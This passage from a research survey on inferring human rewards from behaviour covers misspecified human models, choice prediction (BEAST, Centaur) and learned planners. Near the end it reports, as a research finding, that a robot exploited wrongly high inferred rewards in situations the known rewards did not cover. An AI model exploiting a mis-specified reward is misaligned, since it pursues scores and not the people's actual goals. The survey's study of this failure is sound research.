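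Behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. Suppose a system assumes that a woman's discount factor is 0.95. It can't rule out a reward that adds 950 points when she enters the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 on the next step. At that discount factor, the loss is worth 950 when she enters, so the two cancel and her behaviour doesn't change. If her discount factor is really 0.94, the loss is worth only 940. Each visit to the kitchen then appears to be worth 10 points, and a system that acts on this reward with the correct discount factor will make pointless detours there. Larger bonuses and losses would have the same effect with a smaller error.

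A wrong belief about the world has a similar effect. If a door opens 90% of the time, a bonus of 1,000 points when it opens and a loss of 9,000 when it sticks cancel out on average. If it opens only 89% of the time, each attempt loses an average of 100 points.

Skalse and Abate also prove that very different rewards can produce almost the same behaviour under any human model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward. For example, with a beta of 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the size of a reward, so it counts these opposite preferences as maximally different even though neither person cares much. That makes the result sound worse than it would be for these two people, but a system that always picks the higher-scoring option would still make opposite choices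 for them.

Hong and colleagues prove a milder result for the discount factor. An error in it changes the predicted behaviour at most in proportion to the error's size, so under their conditions the squared reward error has a similar limit. But the limit can be too high to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it allows a divergence as high as 500. A model that gave each of the person's choices a millionth of its true probability would have a divergence of only about 14.

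The two groups disagree mainly because they allow different rewards. If the only unknown is the value of a goal, the reward can't include a hidden bonus in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate object that assuming a unique reward is unrealistic in most cases. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between rewards, since doubling a reward increases that distance without changing which behaviour is better.

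The kitchen example depends on a reward that almost nobody would have, and a prior favouring small or simple rewards would make that reward very unlikely. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can remove such cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Structure in the reward can therefore protect against mistakes in the human model. A designer who leaves the reward almost unrestricted depends more on getting people's patience and beliefs right.

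### What short-sightedness reveals

A system that models people's mistakes correctly can also learn from them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) place a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid with two rewards and a hole to avoid. The farther reward is worth 4 and the nearer one either 0 or 1. A rational agent takes the detour around the hole to the farther reward in both cases, so its route reveals nothing about the nearer one's value. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1, but not if worth 0. An observer who knows the agent is short-sighted can therefore tell the two cases apart.

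Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the system had to work out which of four weights a driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane whatever weight they put on speed. Those who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The system initially gave the true weight a probability of 25%. This typically stayed the same for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, but rose to about 44% for those who planned five steps ahead and 50% for those who planned three.

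In 20 randomly generated worlds, every bias tested except a form of loss aversion was, at some strength and given enough data, more informative about an agent's reward than perfect rationality. Even random error can help. A rational agent always takes a positive reward over nothing, whatever its size. An agent that makes random errors, with a beta of 1, takes a reward of 1 with probability 73% and a reward of 2 with probability 88%, so how often it takes a reward reveals how much it values it.

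The benefit disappears if the system assumes the wrong kind of person. Return to the grid, and suppose the system knows that the farther reward is worth 4 but thinks the nearer one is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. It is really worth 1. The agent can't see far enough ahead to consider the larger reward, so it goes to the nearer one. Ignoring slips and travelling time, and with a beta of 1 for the noisily rational model, Bayes' rule gives:

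| Value of the nearer reward | Before the trip | After it, assuming noisy rationality | After it, assuming short-sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 (true) | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% | 25% |

A system that assumes noisy rationality would have done better to ignore the trip and keep its prior. After a second identical trip, it assigns the true value a probability of less than 1%, so more data makes the mistake worse. Chan and colleagues also found in their simulations that assuming noisy rationality could be worse than keeping the prior.

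The human model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a system that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Modelling a short planning horizon as steep discounting also helped, although the two are different kinds of short-sightedness. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's, because Skalse and Abate study the worst possible case, while Chan and colleagues average over simulated cases. But each simulated agent had only one main bias, and a designer working with real people would first have to find out which biases matter.

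### Options the person never had

A human model can correctly describe how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

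Freedman and colleagues simulated different errors in the robot's list of options. Simulated people demonstrated paths across grids containing lava, and the researchers measured how much less reward the robot earned than it would have with the correct list. A negative number means the error helped.

| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of her options | 0.04 |
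| Yes | Included extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | 0.00 |
| No | Included extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Did both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The average in the last row was high because of a few very large losses, and one of the 24 trials accounted for half of it.

The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose someone who dislikes lava must choose between a path with five lava cells and one with six, and takes the first. The robot wrongly assumes that her options were paths with five, two or no lava cells. If it compares rewards of −1 and +1 per lava cell, with beta at 1, her choice favours the conclusion that she likes lava by 160 to 1. Adding the six-cell path that she rejected reduces this to 45 to 1. Also adding an eight-cell path that she never had reduces it to 7 to 1.

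Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that listing too many options is usually safer than listing too few. But extra options can still do harm if they are better than the one the person took. In one test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot inferred the wrong reward and lost 0.67. The peanuts are a similar case. When annotators compare two answers on a screen, the designer at least knows which options were shown, so this problem mainly affects demonstrations and corrections.

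### Teaching or just acting

People who know that a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call this pedagogic behaviour. They call it literal behaviour when a person just does what she wants. In their example, a robot is learning whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

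Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one third if the robot assumes she is acting literally, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person is therefore less certain than it could be, while one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher can become certain of something false.

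Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the first mistake, reading a teacher literally, is never worse than the second, expecting teaching from a literal person. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a robot that reads her literally, so the two of them do at least as well as that robot would with a literal person. And when the person is literal, the robot can't do better than to read her literally.

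They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some knew a learner would see their path and that they would be paid for the learner's success. Mistaking literal people for teachers was significantly worse than the opposite mistake. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though that difference wasn't significant.

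One reason is that the teachers varied. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. But when the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell only to about 90%, which was too small a drop to explain the result. The people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified, and the literal assumption was less sensitive to those departures.

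### What a designer can do

A human model that predicts behaviour better doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences about the reward, so testing its predictions is only a first step. In Milli and Dragan's study, a mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's paths much better than either alone, but it didn't help the robot infer the reward.

They also construct a case in which the better predictor is worse at inference. For example, suppose a host is trying to tell which guests want company and which want quiet. Of six guests who want company, four join the conversation and two read. Of three who want quiet, two leave the room and one reads. Model 1 correctly predicts that guests who want company read a third of the time, while model 2 predicts two thirds. Both models are right about the guests who want quiet.

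Model 1 makes the guests' behaviour four times as probable as model 2 does. But only the three readers are hard to interpret, and two of them want company. If the host starts by assuming that guests are equally likely to want company or quiet, model 1 gives each reader a 50% chance of wanting company and model 2 gives 67%, so model 2 is better at inference. This is because model 2's error cancels the error in the host's prior. If the host knew that twice as many guests want company as quiet, model 1 would be better at both prediction and inference.

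A good test should therefore include people whose rewards the designer knows. Knox and colleagues did this by telling people what each outcome in the delivery game was worth. The designer can then check whether a human model recovers the reward, although people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

A designer can also keep several human models and let the data change their weights. In the grid example, suppose noisy rationality and short-sightedness start equally likely. After one trip to the nearer reward, the probability of short-sightedness rises to 81%. The true value of the reward then has a probability of 21%, compared with 5% under noisy rationality alone. The designer still has to choose which models to include, because behaviour can't determine the human model without assumptions.

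If every human model on the list is bad, Bayes' rule still favours the least bad one. Suppose someone makes 20 choices between two options. Whatever the reward, one model gives each choice she makes a probability of 30% and the other gives it 20%. Both predict her choices worse than a coin toss would, but if the two models start out equally likely, the first ends up favoured by more than 3,000 to 1.

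One remedy is to add a model with a beta of zero, under which choices are random and carry no information about the reward. This model gives each of her choices a probability of 50%. Even if the model's own probability starts at only 1%, it rises above 99%, so the system's beliefs about the reward stay close to the prior. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues' robot lowers its confidence after a push that its features can't explain. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe default policy if a person does something impossible under its model.

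These checks can miss a bias that looks like an ordinary preference. If the nearer reward in the grid could have been worth as much as 8, noisy rationality would have predicted each trip to it with 98% probability, and the fit would have seemed excellent. A system that also kept the short-sighted model would have a reason to test the agent from another starting point, such as one within a few steps of both rewards. If the agent then chose the reward worth 4, the earlier trips would no longer suggest that it preferred the other.

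## How much data does it take to do without psychological theory?

A designer who can't decide which models of human behavior to include could try to learn one from data. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on choices between gambles, which theorists have tried to predict for almost 300 years. Between 2015 and 2021, the training sets grew from 90 pairs of gambles to nearly 10,000.

### Ninety pairs of gambles

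In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, entrants predicted what share of people would choose one gamble over another. They could train their models on 90 pairs of gambles, each described by about a dozen numbers, including payoffs and probabilities. The organisers scored predictions for new pairs by mean squared error. Predicting 60% when 70% of people choose a gamble gives a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01.

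*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) lists the results. The last column is the square root of the error, or the typical miss in percentage points.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0739 | 27 |
| Best standard machine learning method | 0.0552 | 23 |
| BEAST, a psychological model | 0.0099 | 10 |
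| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Several learning methods combined, using BEAST's ingredients and predictions | 0.0070 | 8 |

BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, combines a gamble's average payoff with the results of imagined draws. Suppose someone can have $16 for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of paying $1, a 10% chance each of paying $44 and $48, and a 20% chance of paying $50. The gamble's average payoff is $19.80, which favours taking it. The imagined draws reflect four tendencies. Expecting the worst favours the certain $16. Treating all four outcomes as equally likely favours the gamble, which would then average $35.75. Considering only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss favours neither, since every outcome is a gain. Avoiding immediate regret favours the $16, because the gamble pays less 60% of the time.

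A neural network starts with none of this and has to learn it from 90 examples. The last row of the table shows that machine learning could improve on BEAST, but only by using BEAST.

### Two hundred and ten pairs

A machine learning entry that used BEAST won the next competition, in 2018, when entrants had 210 pairs to train on. According to the competition report, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), the winning algorithm was an ordinary one, but its inputs included BEAST's prediction for each pair and 13 features that researchers had derived from BEAST's mechanisms. The report, which Griffiths co-wrote, therefore doesn't support the conclusion that 210 pairs were enough to do without psychology, which is what Ho and Griffiths suggest when they describe the successful models as relatively generic.

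Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The best entry without machine learning, a model based heavily on BEAST, came second and was not significantly worse than the winner. The organisers calculated that one would have to observe about 24 other people choosing between the same two gambles to predict the next person's choices better than the winning model did. About 15 would be enough to do better than the entry without theory.

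The choice of theory matters too. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on pairs where people chose without seeing any results. BEAST's error was 0.0100, while the better of two versions of prospect theory had an error of 0.0198. A rule of thumb called the priority heuristic had an error of 0.2378, which means its predictions typically missed by 49 percentage points. Using a theory's predictions as an input to a learning algorithm always improved on the theory alone, but BEAST still did much better than the other theories.

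However, psychologists' comparisons don't all give the same result. *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models in which a version of prospect theory best predicted individuals' choices. The competition results above concern the average choices of a group, so the best theory may depend on whether a designer wants to predict one user or many.

### Ten thousand pairs

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles. They trained several neural networks on the data, each with a different theory built into its structure. One network, for example, had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility curve. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people would prefer.

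| What the network assumes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: payoffs have subjective values, and people use the true probabilities | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory: people also distort the probabilities | 82.3% |
| A mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |
| Almost nothing | 84.8% |

The network with almost no assumptions beat every existing theory, including BEAST, which had done better with small amounts of data. The network's main advantage was that it evaluated both gambles together. The first two networks gave a gamble the same value whatever the alternative was, but people's choices didn't follow that rule.

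Peterson and colleagues then built the mixture of theories to capture this dependence. It has two curves for the value of money, one of which is loss-averse, and two for probability, one of which exaggerates small chances. Small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each curve. The mixture predicted new choices about as well as the unconstrained network, with less data. When the researchers fitted it to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

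With 10,000 pairs, then, a designer could match the best theory-based model without using any theory. But in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that theory can still improve predictions at this scale. They tested BEAST-GB, the hybrid that won in 2018, on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, and it worked well in experimental settings it had not been trained on. Peterson and colleagues had used the unconstrained network to estimate the best possible accuracy, so their estimate may be too low.

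We can't infer from these figures how many comparisons a chatbot's reward model needs. A dozen numbers fully describe a pair of gambles, but two written answers can differ in far more ways. A language reward model also starts from a network that has already learned a great deal from text, so it doesn't have the problem the networks had in 2015.

### Learning a theory first, then correcting it

Bourgin and colleagues used a psychological theory, BEAST, as a starting point that data could correct. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how people would choose between them. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then trained it further on real people's choices. They kept the adjustments in this second round very small, so that the network would correct BEAST's mistakes while keeping the rest of what it had learned.

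On the 2015 competition data, the error fell to 0.0053, 24% lower than the previous best. On the 2018 data, it fell to 0.0048, 16% lower than the winning entry. Once trained, the network needed only the description of the gambles, with no features derived from psychology.

The researchers then measured how this benefit changes with the amount of data, using 13,006 pairs of gambles. They set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing.

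| Real training pairs, approximately | Reduction in error from learning BEAST first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 100 pairs, learning BEAST first reduced the error from 0.039 to 0.016, or from a typical miss of 20 points to 13. With about 400 pairs, the pretrained network's error was 0.0138, slightly below the 0.0141 that a random forest, the best of the other kinds of method tested, reached with all the data. With more than 10,000 pairs, learning BEAST first made almost no difference to accuracy, but it still helped the network learn faster.

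The network in effect starts with a prior that data can override. But the test was favourable, because the researchers drew the 13,006 pairs from the 100,000 they had generated for BEAST. It doesn't show how much the theory would help with unfamiliar kinds of choice. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) begins to address this by applying the same method to gambles described in words.

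### Centaur and its critics

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a single model meant to predict many kinds of human choices. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on written records of psychology experiments. Each record contains the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and any feedback they got. Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

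*Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the records used to train Centaur covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, about 40 times as many choices as Bourgin and colleagues collected. Centaur outperformed the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that it also outperformed those models and the original Llama on tasks missing from its training data. Binz and colleagues found that smaller models, and models without the extra training, predicted behaviour in new settings less consistently. They also used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate how long people would take to respond.

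Centaur has no psychological theory built in, but it starts from Llama, whose training text includes a vast amount of writing about what people want and do. Centaur therefore shows that a language model's general knowledge can replace a formal theory, but not that 10 million choices would be enough without that knowledge.

One criticism of Centaur is that it may have learned to predict a participant's choices from her earlier choices alone. If she repeats her previous choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without using any information about the options. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes two groups that tested for this. Xie and Zhu gave Centaur only the earlier choices, while Liu and Ding also tried removing the instructions or replacing them with misleading ones.

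The same paper points out that each group used only four experiments. Their tests also didn't separate the effect of the records' content from the effect of their layout. Centaur might use a description of the options in the usual place only as a cue that a choice comes next. Deleting the description would then make its predictions worse, even though it had never used the content. A better test would keep the layout and change the content.

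*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur for imitating behaviour without the process behind it. Its example is the two-step task, in which a participant's first choice usually leads to one set of options but occasionally to another. Suppose a participant chooses the left door, ends up in the room that the right door usually leads to, and wins a prize there. Someone who repeats what worked would choose left again, while someone who considers where each door usually leads would switch to the right. Centaur reproduced people's mixture of these strategies, but it has no explicit mechanism for working out where each door leads.

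Pirolli makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He adds that, before their paper appeared in *Nature*, Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to have built the first unified model of human cognition.

A designer who only needs predictions could accept both points, because the predictions may be useful whatever produces them. The shortcut objection is more serious in practice, because a model that mostly continues a person's earlier pattern will be little help when she faces a new kind of decision. Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks is some evidence that it does more than that.

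A large dataset can help improve a psychological theory as well as replace one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* describes how Binz and colleagues used Centaur to revise an interpretable model of one task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur. Ho and Griffiths report an earlier use of this approach on more than 10 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should hit when a collision is unavoidable. Researchers used a neural network to find which features a simpler model was missing, then added them to the simpler model.

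### Why a good prediction is not a reward

Reward learning also has to determine which outcomes are better for someone, and Peterson and colleagues' two most accurate models leave this undetermined in different ways.

The unconstrained network takes in two gambles and gives the probability that people will choose the first. It doesn't score each gamble separately, so it could predict circular preferences, which no reward function would fit.

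The mixture of theories has two curves for the value of money. If the loss-averse curve gets most of the weight in one choice and little in the next, the model may predict both choices correctly. An assistant that manages someone's savings would still need to know which curve, if either, describes how bad a loss is for her. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead uses a learned, fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble. The model needs this probability to predict choices accurately, but an assistant choosing on someone's behalf shouldn't make the same mistake.

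The clearest experimental evidence comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), the attempt to learn a planner that Shah discussed in his interview with Filan. The paper simulated 12 kinds of agent, with and without biases, moving through small mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Half of the agents made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned, then worked backwards through the network to find the reward.

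One version learned the planner from 7,000 examples where the agent's reward was known, then inferred the reward in another 1,000. A second version had no known rewards. It began with a planner trained to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers measured how much of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward. Averaged over all 12 agents, the results were:

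| Human model | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Neural planner that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Neural planner that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Neural planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Neural planner that starts near perfect and adapts | 86.4% |

Learning the planner was therefore better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned only approximately, which reduced the reward it recovered. When the agent planned perfectly, a method that calculated plans exactly recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. They called for a middle ground between flexible learning and assumptions based on known biases.

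Their full results support a narrower conclusion. The exact method also did better for all five biased agents that made no random errors. But for some agents that did make random errors, it recovered only about 9% of the reward, and its average over all 12 agents was 71.9%. An exact planner is better when its assumptions are slightly wrong, but it can be much worse when they are badly wrong. A planner that allowed for the right amount of random error might have avoided the worst of these failures.

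The same experiments show how far prediction and reward can diverge. The researchers also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves after they rearranged the walls. For the agent that planned perfectly, the results were:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner, starting near perfect | 63.6% | 88.5% |
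| Learned planner, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the agent's behaviour was almost useless for finding its reward. Without a starting assumption, the network could fit the behaviour with a strange planner and an equally strange reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The prediction scores are somewhat unreliable, because several moves in a maze are often equally good and a method can lose points for predicting one the agent didn't make. Still, a designer who chose the human model with the highest predictive accuracy would have picked the worst of the three for finding the reward.

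### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples for which the reward is already known. One part of the network summarises what the person did. Another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given situation.

The behaviour doesn't have to be competent. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for a point offset from its goal, in some cases its mirror image. A method that assumes competent behaviour would mistake that point for the goal. A network trained on examples with known rewards can learn to correct for the error, because the examples pair each movement with its goal. It couldn't do this if the arm went to the same point whatever its goal, because the movement would then carry no information about the goal.

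In another test, the arm gestured towards where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer to it. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the behaviour scored zero or less.

The approach needs a lot of labelled data for harder tasks. In the following tests, the arm circled around a point away from its goal:

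| Training tasks | Situations with known rewards, per task | Score for reaching | Score for picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried the method on Shah and colleagues' mazes. With about 5,000 examples, it came close to the best possible result for every kind of agent and always matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards. This suggests that the approximate planner was the main obstacle in the earlier study. Schwarzer and colleagues see their results as support for Sutton's bitter lesson.

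They also prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. The proof requires the behaviour in training and in use to come from the same source, which is a strong assumption for real people. Researchers can create known rewards by paying participants for particular outcomes in a game, but people may plan differently when they cook their own dinner. A network trained on the game could then infer the wrong goals from how they cook.

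The known rewards also have to cover the situations the trained system will reach. When they didn't, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong situations, and the robot exploited them. More examples of human behaviour wouldn't fix this, because the missing information is how good those situations are.

In all these tests, the rewards came from a simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate rewards from people's preferences, occasional ratings or facial expressions. But to turn a preference or a smile into a number, a designer needs a rule for how people express what they want, the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid.
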